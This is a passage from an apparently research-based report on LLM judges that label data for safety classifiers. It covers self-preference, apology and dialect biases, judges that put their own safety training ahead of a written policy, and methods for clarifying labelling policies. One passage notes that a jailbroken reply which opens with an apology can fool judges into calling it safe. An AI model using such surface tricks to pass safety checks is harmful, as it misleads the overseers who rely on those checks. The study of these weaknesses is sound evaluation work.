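A project outside safety, on classifying police records, shows how a team can find a bias of this kind and still train on it. Andrews (2026) describes the project in *Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely*, on the website of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). The team was searching about 2.8 million pages of California police misconduct files for notices informing officers that they were under investigation. Having people or a large model read every page would have cost too much, so the team trained a one-megabyte classifier to find the first page of each notice.

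GPT-4o-mini first labeled 1,648 sampled pages using only their text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed those labels using both the text and an image of each page, and people checked 462 of the pages. Claude and the people agreed on 91.5% of the about 460 pages where both gave a clear answer.

The disagreements covered about 39 pages and followed a pattern. On boundary cases, such as memos summoning an officer to an interview or ordering them to hand in equipment, Claude flagged about three times as many pages as it should have. The team recorded this as a known bias and didn't correct it.

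The researchers then tested classifiers in two ways. In cross-validation, they split all the pages into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. About 72% of these test labels came from model review. In the other test, they trained only on the 1,186 pages that people hadn't checked and tested on the 462 that people had.

An ensemble of the chosen classifier and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) did better in cross-validation, but the gain disappeared on the human gold set. Andrews concludes that the ensemble had learned the model reviewer's labelling quirks. This is plausible because a more flexible classifier can fit such quirks more closely. But Andrews doesn't report the size of the gain, and notices were more common in the gold set than in the other pages, so chance or the difference in pages may have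 contributed.

The simpler classifier still worked well. Its published scores imply that it found 101 of the 109 notices in the gold set and raised 38 false alarms. Like Claude, it leaned towards flagging. The false alarms can't all be due to Claude's labels, because the team also gave notices extra weight in training, which pushes a classifier towards flagging.

### Text from the same or a related model

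Safety datasets often contain chatbot replies, and the judge may have written some of them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, which were shown in random order and without the models' names. For every answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven.

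All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. In consultations with a simulated patient, the gap was 0.53 to 0.62 positions. Showing who wrote each answer reduced the gap slightly, so hiding the names doesn't protect against this bias. Part of the 1.22 comes from how the gap is measured, because the other judges also move their own answers up, which pushes the rest down. If all eight judges are equally biased, each moves its own answer up by about 1.07 positions.

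Judges also favour text from related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open models compared pairs of answers, and no judge evaluated its own answers. Over 9,312 comparisons, answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in their own family than from the other three. Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs didn't shrink the effect. Familiarity may explain much of it, since the judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%.

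Some older evidence of self-preference is weaker than it looked. A judge may choose its own wrong answer only because it can't solve the problem and is guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In reruns of four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant.

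However, guessing is a poor explanation for Ansari and colleagues' result. Guessing would pull a judge's ranking of its own answers towards the middle, raising weak answers and lowering strong ones, but every judge in the study ranked its own answers higher.

The bias is probably smaller when a judge applies a written policy than when it ranks answers by quality. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points on a medical benchmark with detailed criteria, but that bias was comparatively low on criteria that are easier to verify. "Does the reply name a dose?" is easier to verify than "Is the reply responsible?", so it leaves less room for bias.

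### Apologies and other surface features

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested judges on safety with 2,303 pairs of replies to prompts about subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. In one test, they paired each reply with a copy that opened with an apology and a refusal but was otherwise identical. A judge that looked only at the content would have called every pair a tie. On a scale where 100 means always choosing the apologetic copy as safer, GPT-4 Turbo scored 97 and GPT-4o scored 83. Cohere's Command R favored the original, scoring −49, and its larger version, Command R Plus, was almost unaffected.

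The effect was weaker when the replies came from two different models. Adding an apology to one model's replies then changed its win rate by at most 15 points. Swapping the order of the replies had a larger effect, up to 29 points. Larger judges agreed with human raters more often, but they weren't consistently harder to mislead, so good agreement with people doesn't show that a judge is responding to the right features.

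These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. Choosing the safer of two replies is also a different task from labelling a single reply. But a jailbroken chatbot can easily produce a reply that apologises and then explains how to build a weapon. If the judge labels such replies safe, the classifier can learn to treat an apology as a sign that a reply is safe.

The wording of the prompt also affects a model's labels. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites work in which one model rated the same implicitly abusive sentence harmful under one prompt template and neutral under another. If a team labels its whole dataset with one template, that template's biases affect all the labels.

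### Dialect and identity

The dialect bias in the numerical example has been measured in real models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models 20 pairs of messages with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in African American English. On average, models called the African American English version toxic 9.1 percentage points more often, and 18 of the 19 showed a difference in this direction. All 19 also rated it angrier. Törnberg built the dialect versions from a list of documented grammatical features, so they may contain more of these features than ordinary messages do.

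Names had a much smaller effect. When only the name in a short biography changed, Black names raised the rate of "aggressive" ratings by 1.2 points, and the difference was statistically significant for only one model.

The judge's extra errors probably fall on particular wordings rather than on a random 9% of messages. If the judge almost always misreads a certain phrase as a threat, the classifier can learn the same mistake, even though the average gap of 9 points is far below the 50% at which a classifier's verdict flips.

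The 19 models came from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China, so a quirk of one company's training can't explain the result. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews evidence of causes that many developers may share. Automated filters for quality and toxicity remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from training data, and reward models often give text in the dialect lower scores.

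### The judge's own safety training

A judge may also apply the standards from its own safety training instead of the written policy when the two differ. Willner (2026) says in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* that even frontier models tend to do this. Willner previously headed trust and safety at OpenAI and co-founded Zentropi, which makes a competing labelling model, CoPE.

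The company's tests suggest that the effect can vary widely between policies. In *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o caught 93% of violations under self-harm policies but only 17% under harassment policies, where it raised no false alarms. It may have applied a narrower definition of harassment than the one in the policies. But the CoPE model also did worst on harassment, which the researchers say could be due to inconsistent data.

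A better test keeps the content fixed and changes the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 265 images. A medical policy might allow an image of a naked body, while a family policy blocks it. On a score that credits a model only for handling such reversals correctly, Gemini 3 Flash reached 50.6%, GPT-5.4 45.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 18.8%. A model can also fail by misreading the image, so these scores don't measure the effect of prior training alone.

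In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took text conversations that violated a policy, deleted only the violated rules, and checked whether a model's verdict changed to "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%, although its developers had trained it to follow custom policies. These are small models, and a strong judge would probably do better.

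Strong models also have trouble with unfamiliar policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name every rule that a conversation violated. GPT-5.5 found the exact set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, and in 35.3% when some rules created exceptions to others. When the researchers rewrote the policies around invented concepts, GPT-5.5 found the exact set in 12.9% of cases. This task is much harder than choosing between "safe" and "unsafe". The invented policies are also harder to read, so prior training explains only some of the drop.

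### Do classifiers inherit the bias?

The studies of self-preference, apologies and dialect measured bias in judges. None of them trained a safety classifier on the judge's labels to see whether the classifier showed the same bias.

Classifiers can inherit bias from human labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the best-known work. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that widely used hate-speech datasets linked features of African American English to toxicity, and that models trained on them were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. Similarly, if a word for an identity, such as "gay", appears mostly in abusive training examples, a classifier may treat the word itself as a sign of abuse.

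There is less evidence for labels from language models. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) found that language models overused a default category when they labelled Bengali social media posts. Classifiers of every architecture tested then did well on tasks dominated by that category but failed to generalise to the categories that people had identified, because the mistake came from the labels.

Hakimi and colleagues' TikTok experiment is the closest to a safety task. Qwen3.5 flagged too many comments, and the classifiers trained on its labels leaned further towards false alarms than those trained on human labels. This is consistent with the classifiers inheriting Qwen3.5's bias, though the researchers didn't trace individual errors from the judge to the classifier.

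A classifier can also continue to reflect the policy behind its training labels after the team has changed that policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 4, which Meta had trained on its own harm categories, on posts from the social network Bluesky. Even with Bluesky's policy in the prompt, Llama Guard had an F1 score of 0.24 out of 1 on random posts, while the general model it was based on scored 0.44. Fewer than 30 of the 1,000 random posts were unsafe, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Llama Guard also did worse than the general model on two other sets with many more unsafe posts.

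The second premise therefore has little support. Judges' errors often follow patterns, and a classifier can learn patterns in its labels, whoever supplied them. Few studies have measured how much a particular judge's bias affects a safety classifier. A team could measure this by training two classifiers on the same messages, one with the judge's labels and one with human labels, and comparing their false alarms on matched pairs like Törnberg's.

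### Why the judge's own test set can't reveal the bias

A test set with the judge's labels rewards a classifier for repeating the judge's mistakes, so it can favour the worse of two classifiers. Suppose the judge also labels a test set with the same mix of messages as the second dataset above, and makes the same 500 errors:

| Classifier | Error rate by the judge's labels | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
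| Blocks all harmless dialect messages | 3% | 8% |
| Gets every message right | 5% | 0% |

The biased classifier disagrees with the judge only on the 300 harmless dialect messages that the judge labelled correctly, while the perfect classifier disagrees on all 500 that the judge got wrong. A team that relied on this test would therefore choose the biased classifier.

Cross-validation doesn't solve the problem, because the judge labelled all the data. Having a second model label the test set may not solve it either. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) compared several models' labels for YouTube replies with human ones. On the roughly 80% of replies that weren't easy, the models' labels agreed more with one another than with the human labels. If the second judge makes the same mistakes as the first, a classifier that has learned those mistakes will still be scored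 as correct.

### Remedies

Using judges from different developers helps with biases that differ between them. If each judge favours its own company's replies, the others on a mixed panel can outvote it. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across the four families. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got their best results from three judges picked partly because their biases pointed in opposite directions, but apologies and the order of the replies still affected the panel's verdicts.

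A panel's majority vote can't correct a bias that nearly all its members share. Any three of Törnberg's 19 models would include at least two that leaned towards labelling African American English as toxic. Choosing the judge that best matches human labels may not help either, because *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* found no significant link between a model's F1 and its bias.

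Checking each group separately can reveal such a bias. In the numerical example, the judge is 95% accurate on both datasets, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. But a random gold set of 500 messages would contain about 40 harmless dialect messages, and in the second dataset the judge would mislabel about 25 of them. Detecting a smaller bias requires a larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 14%, a team needs about 165 harmless messages from each group.

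Matched pairs take less work because nobody has to decide the correct label. If the judge labels a message safe in one dialect and unsafe in another, one of the labels is wrong. The same method can test whether apologies, names or the order of replies affect the judge's labels. Dialect tests need someone who knows the dialect well enough to keep the meaning the same, and the method finds only the biases that the team thinks to test.

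Limiting the direction of changes, as Avinash and colleagues planned to do for images, helps only if the team knows which way the judge errs. A rule that allows changes only to "safe" would stop the judge from mislabelling harmless dialect messages, but it would let through every mistaken change caused by an apology. The reverse rule would block the apology mistakes but let through the dialect ones. A team could set the direction separately for each group or type of message, but it would first need the group checks to show which direction to forbid.

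When a judge ignores the policy, the team can change the judge's training. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on contradictory policies, so that the same message was a violation under one and acceptable under another. The model could get both labels right only by reading the policy. On harassment, CoPE caught 78% of violations and GPT-4o caught 17%, though 31% of the messages CoPE flagged were false alarms. The researchers built most of their training labels with a tool based on GPT-4 and reviewed only the examples where its labels differed between two wordings of a policy. Their review would have missed any error the tool made under both wordings.

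A human gold set is the most general safeguard because it can reveal a bias nobody suspected, provided it contains enough of the affected messages. In the HRDAG project, the human gold set showed that the ensemble's apparent gain was worthless. The people who label the set must not see the judge's answers.

### Human labels are biased too

Replacing the judge with people doesn't remove systematic bias. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a 2022 study found that annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) uses the same formula for labels from people and from models, which includes a systematic bias and noise that averages to zero. Taking more labels from the same source reduces the noise but leaves the bias.

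A fair comparison has to put people and the judge through the same tests. A varied group of annotators has different biases, which can partly cancel out in a vote. But the judge's biases are easier to measure, because a team can run thousands of matched pairs through it in an afternoon, change the prompt, and run them again. Human annotators would soon notice that they were reading the same message twice.

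If crowd workers and the judge both mistake a dialect for aggression, their labels will agree, so reviewing only the disputed labels won't correct the error. A team that suspects a shared bias also has to send some agreed examples in that dialect to people who know it.

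## Disputes caused by an unclear policy

Judge relabelling and routing both leave the written policy unchanged. If the policy has no rule for threats in fiction, the dispute over the crime story will recur with the next story that contains a threat. A third response is to correct the policy and then label the affected examples again.

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early method for using label disputes to clarify a policy. Policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same examples from the written policy without seeing their answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, look for the wording that caused the difference, and clarify it. They repeat this until they are satisfied with the policy.

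### Telling an unclear rule from a mistake

A new rule helps only if the policy caused the dispute, rather than a mistake or a difference in values. Comparing what each side cites can help identify the cause. If one side cites the ban on threats, the other cites the exemption for depictions, and both quote the policy correctly, the policy needs revision.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found such disputes over OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. They generated requests that set two values against each other, such as one for a story that makes shoplifting look exciting, with no moral lesson. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Spec. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss'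 kappa for all three was 0.42. Much of the disagreement arose because the judges read the same principles differently.

The answers also suggested problems in the document. When five models answer a request in very different ways, at least one answer should comply unless the rules contradict each other. A majority of the judges faulted all five answers on 9.7% of the requests where the answers varied most, compared with 0.7% where they varied least. The researchers designed these requests to cause conflicts, so ordinary messages would probably expose far fewer.

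### One policy in two wordings

Chakrabarti and colleagues needed clear policies to train CoPE, the labelling model described earlier. They looked for unclear wording with a method they call binocular labelling:

1. The team writes a policy.
2. Claude 3 Opus rewrites it in different words with the same meaning, and the team tidies up the result.
3. SafetyKit, a labelling tool built on GPT-4, labels the same messages under each wording.
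4. The team sets aside the messages whose two labels match. People read the rest and choose the label that follows the policy more faithfully.
5. The team revises the policy to remove the ambiguities it has found, and returns to step 2.

The team stopped when the F1 between the two sets of labels was above 0.9. F1 normally compares labels with correct ones, but here it compares one pass with the other. If each pass labels 2,000 of 10,000 messages unsafe, an F1 of 0.9 means that both passes labeled the same 1,800 messages unsafe. They disagree on the remaining 200 from each pass, and people read only those 400 messages.

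Suppose one wording forbids "threats" and the other forbids "statements of intent to harm someone". SafetyKit might label the crime story unsafe under the first and safe under the second, because a fictional debt collector has no real intent. The mismatch would show the team that its policy doesn't make clear whether a character's threat is a violation.

Comparing labels from the two wordings doesn't reveal a misreading that occurs under both. If the policy exempts fiction but SafetyKit fails to apply the exemption whenever a threat sounds realistic, it will probably do so in both passes. Missing rules are just as hard to find. If the original policy has no rule for song lyrics, a faithful rewrite has none either, and SafetyKit will tend to label lyrics the same way both times. Chakrabarti and colleagues define a clear policy as one that independent readers would apply identically, but their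 stopping rule compares two passes by the same tool.

They also avoided rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, and they concede that highly subjective categories may not reach the 0.9 threshold. The method is therefore least useful for some of the questions that cause the most disputes.

### Long definitions and several models

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) use models from different companies to find gaps in the policy, because such models are less likely to fill a gap in the same way. When the models disagree on a conversation, an AI agent traces the dispute to a section of the policy and drafts a correction. A person accepts, changes or rejects it, and the models label the conversations again.

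The result is a long document, which the researchers call a constitution, for each category of harm. The harassment constitution has more than 300 lines. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, and includes worked examples and rulings on edge cases. The labels also separate intent (the user is trying to cause or obtain harm) from content (harmful material appears in the conversation).

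Four annotators used these documents to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing chatbots. The researchers compared three of the annotators with three models, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, which read the same documents. The table shows how often each group failed to agree unanimously on intent:

| Category | Three people, per 1,000 | Three models, per 1,000 | Approximate number of conversations |
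|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 | 118 and 33 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 | 17 and 15 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 | 9 and 5 |

The difference amounts to about two conversations for harassment. It is large for non-violent crime, but one kind of request may explain most of it. The researchers list 100 cases like "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?", which three of the four annotators didn't flag, although the document names piracy as a crime. A short reminder about piracy might have removed much of the human disagreement.

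Berlin and Swanda also examined the 91 cases where the majority of people and the majority of models gave different labels for intent. They found two patterns in the human labels:

- Annotators chose a single category when several applied. For example, two of the four didn't mark a request for racist insults against a classmate as harassment, probably because they had filed it under hate speech.
- Annotators flagged messages that sounded harmful without checking the required elements. Two of the four marked a request to write a bomb threat as harassment, although it had no identifiable target.

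The researchers argue that people can't keep such a long document in mind while they label. This is plausible, but nobody labelled the same conversations from a short definition, so the experiment doesn't show whether the length caused the mistakes.

In a second test, six models labelled conversations from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, once under a one-paragraph definition and once under the long one. The test measured how often each of the other five models disagreed with Opus 4.6. The best-known result is also the largest fall among the 30 comparisons. GPT-5.4 Mini's disagreements on harassing intent fell 57-fold, from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations. Gemini's disagreements on hateful content fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

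Part of the fall may come from narrower definitions. Berlin and Swanda credit explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target and insults aimed at the chatbot. If a definition excludes most of the contested messages, the models will label nearly everything safe, so they will agree on nearly everything even if they rarely flag the same violations. Kappa would have corrected for this agreement by chance. In one of the samples, only 16 conversations counted as harassment under the long definition.

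### Does agreement mean the labels are right?

It is easy to write a bad rule that everyone applies the same way. If a policy classified every message containing "kill" as unsafe, all six models would agree almost perfectly, and all would wrongly flag the question about the Python process.

Berlin and Swanda's first harassment definition had a milder form of this problem. It was precise, but it missed 65% of the harassment in HarmBench and had an F1 of 0.47. Of the 26 conversations it missed, 17 contained requests for fabricated, defamatory claims about named politicians. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. After a series of small corrections, the definition still missed 48%, though its F1 rose to 0.65.

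The researchers aren't consistent about whose labels to trust. They say annotators who flag criticism of public figures are failing to follow the document, but when annotators flag attacks on politicians that the document misses, they fault the document. Either view can be right for a particular message, since criticism differs from defamation. Agreement between models doesn't show which view is right, so somebody has to decide what the category should cover.

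Berlin and Swanda also have a commercial interest in the result. They work for Cisco AI Defense, whose platform uses these definitions, and they conclude that the approach produces better labels than human annotation. They haven't published the documents because these contain detailed examples of harmful behaviour. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the models or the annotators followed the documents better.

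Researchers at Princeton University and the Carnegie Endowment found a similar drop in disagreement using a different method (He, Nadeem et al., 2025, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*). They took 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles for Claude and had five open models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the conversations.

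The researchers then had a model rewrite five unclear rules. To test each new version, they told a judge to read it in 12 ways borrowed from legal practice, such as narrowly or broadly. They measured disagreement among the 12 readings by entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of readings under which a conversation complies. The entropy H is 0 when all 12 readings lead to the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly. On 5,000 new conversations, average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 under the original rules to 0.02–0.10 under the best rewrites.

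One of the original rules required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The rewrite only forbids promoting or condoning them. A soup recipe complies with the new rule but breaks a literal reading of the old one, because it doesn't oppose them. Most of the seven people who compared the chosen rewrites with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, but disagreement probably fell partly because the new rule requires less. The researchers acknowledge that more consistent judgements may still not match what the rule's author intended.

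### Asking experts for reasons

A revised policy is better tested against labels from people who know what it is supposed to mean. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for a maths tutoring project in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*. Two education experts had written rules for sorting tutors' remarks into 30 classes, such as "giving a hint" or "giving the answer". They then spent six months labelling remarks, discussing their disagreements and revising the rules.

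The researchers went back to the first version of the rules and had six models from different companies apply it to 6,595 remarks that the experts had never seen. They used the models' disagreements to get help from the same experts in three ways:

- The experts edited new rules that a model had drafted from the disagreements.
- The experts answered a model's questions about where one class ends and another begins.
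- The experts labelled disputed remarks and gave a reason for each label, without seeing the models' labels.

In the second and third ways, the model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the new rules after the experts had given their input. The six models then used each version of the rules to label 4,032 other remarks, which the researchers compared with the experts' own labels:

| Rules | Accuracy | Time per expert |
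|---|---|---|
| First version | 53.4% | |
| Model's revision alone | 53.1% | None |
| Model's revision, edited by experts | 52.0–53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Revision based on experts' answers | 55.2–60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Revision based on experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own revision over six months | 57.8% | About 300 hours on the whole project |

Editing a model's draft brought almost no gain. The model had information about other models' disagreement over a remark, but not about which side the experts would take, so its rule was a guess about where to draw the line. An expert who reads a fluent rule may not notice that the line is in the wrong place until they see a real example. With labelling, the expert decides the case first, and the model then writes a rule that fits the decision.

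The experts also spent less than a third as long on editing as on labelling, and they edited the rules for only 12 classes, while their labels and reasons led to changes in 24. Covering more classes can't by itself explain the gain, since the model's own revision covered all the classes and didn't help. But the experts did the labelling last, after practising with the other two methods, which may have improved their reasons.

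The comparison with the six-month revision is less impressive than it looks. The experts made the test labels during those six months and didn't update them when the rules changed, so the final rules may score lower on cases the experts would now label differently. The experts had also worked on the project for about 300 hours each before they gave their reasons. The result shows that three hours can capture much of what experienced people know, but it doesn't show that the experience is unnecessary.

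This was one project with two experts, and it had nothing to do with safety. Even so, a safety team could copy the most successful method with little effort. For that method, He and colleagues needed only 120 labels with reasons, and the policy's writer could produce a similar number in a day or two.

### The crime story, from dispute to new labels

Suppose a team uses this method on the crime story. The team has two more models label it, and their labels also differ, each justified by a different rule. Since both rules could apply, the team sends the story to the policy's writer with several other disputed stories, leaving out all the earlier labels.

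The writer labels it safe and gives a reason: "One invented character threatens another. Nobody real is in danger, and the user hasn't asked for anything to send to a real person." A model turns this into a draft rule:

*A threat in a story is safe if both the speaker and the target are invented. It is unsafe if the target is a real person, or if the user asks for a version to send to someone.*

Before adopting the rule, the team tries it on similar messages:

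| Message | Label under the draft rule |
|---|---|
| The debt collector threatens the shopkeeper in the story | Safe |
| The same story, but the shopkeeper has the name and address of the user's landlord | Unsafe |
| The user asks for the debt collector's line as a text message to send tonight | Unsafe |
| The same story, but the user says the shopkeeper is "based on a man who owes me money" | Unclear |

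The last message shows that the rule also needs to say when a character counts as a real person. The writer decides that a character does only if a reader could identify the person from the conversation, which makes this version safe. The team adds this to the rule, with the first two messages as examples. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the organisation ROOST for a model that applies custom policies, recommends short examples that fall just on either side of the boundary. It also advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", which leave the reader to decide when a rule applies.

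Next, the team looks for every example that the new rule could affect, including those nobody disputed. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 examples are stories that contain threats, and the original label and the judge's label differ on 150 of them. The judge relabels all 400 under the new rule. It might change 30 of the 250 undisputed stories from unsafe to safe, because both earlier labels were based on the threat alone. If the team relabelled only the disputed stories, those 30 would still be labelled unsafe, and the classifier would learn from contradictory examples.

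People should check a sample of the new labels. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from their words, faced the same problem when its old labels no longer matched its clearer guidelines. Relabelling everything was impractical, so the project chose a sample with about twice as many disputed examples as agreed ones.

The team also has to check whether the new rule causes mistakes on other messages. An exemption for stories might lead the judge to pass a message that begins "Let me tell you a story about what happens to people who report me." *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* warns that revisions can have side effects like this, and notes that there is no standard procedure for checking the quality of guidelines. A simple test is to run the judge on a sample of messages that the new rule shouldn't affect, and have a person read any whose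 labels change.

### When a new rule doesn't help

If people disagree because they hold different values, a clearer rule can make them give the same label without changing anyone's mind. For example, a labeller may follow the policy and label realistic threats in a story as safe, but still find them harmful in any story. Higher agreement between labellers therefore doesn't show that users approve of the rule.

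Vague wording can also be deliberate. He, Nadeem and colleagues point out that lawmakers sometimes leave a law vague so that people with different views can support it, or so that it can cover unforeseen situations. Policy writers may have the same reasons, and would then want an adjudicator to use judgement in new cases.

It is also hard to write rules for how much to suspect the user. Under Berlin and Swanda's long definitions, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 still disagreed 191 times on the WildChat conversations. The researchers read a random sample of these disagreements and found most of them truly ambiguous. The models cited different parts of the same document, and a person could choose between their answers only by assuming more or less about the user's motives.

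In one case, a user asked how people smoke meth. GPT-5.4 treated this as a request for help with drug use, while Opus treated it as a request for information. In another, a user wanted to build a botnet (a network of remotely controlled computers) on their own equipment "for learning", and asked how to make it as hard to detect as possible. Opus accepted the stated purpose, but the other five models didn't.

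The documents already include a setting for how cautiously a labeller should flag messages, but the models interpreted "high" and "moderate" differently. A more concrete rule might work better, such as one that makes any request to avoid detection unsafe. That rule would settle the botnet case, but it would also block some security researchers and would not settle the question about meth. The draft rule for the crime story has the same weakness, since a more suspicious writer would have labelled the version about "a man who owes me money" unsafe, and neither writer could be proved wrong from the text.

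Revising a policy further eventually stops helping, but it is hard to know when. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers clarified their guidelines using about 50 trial examples and then had five people label each example, but some disagreements remained. The researchers argue that unclear guidelines weren't the main cause, because all five labels differed from one another on only about 1% of examples. This is weak evidence because an ambiguous rule usually has two plausible readings and would split five people three to two. Asking the annotators which rule they had applied would be a better test.

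Every new rule also makes the policy longer. OpenAI's guide says gpt-oss-safeguard can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 works best. Berlin and Swanda's much longer documents worked well with the smaller version of that model, which disagreed with Opus only slightly more often than the leading models did. GPT-5.4 Nano performed less well. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus did not, often because Nano reacted to a harmful word and did not apply the exception that followed.

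Long policies are also a problem for routing, because adjudicators have to find the rule that applies. A team can help by showing them the relevant sections, as long as it includes the rules supporting each label. An adjudicator who sees only the ban on threats will label the crime story unsafe.
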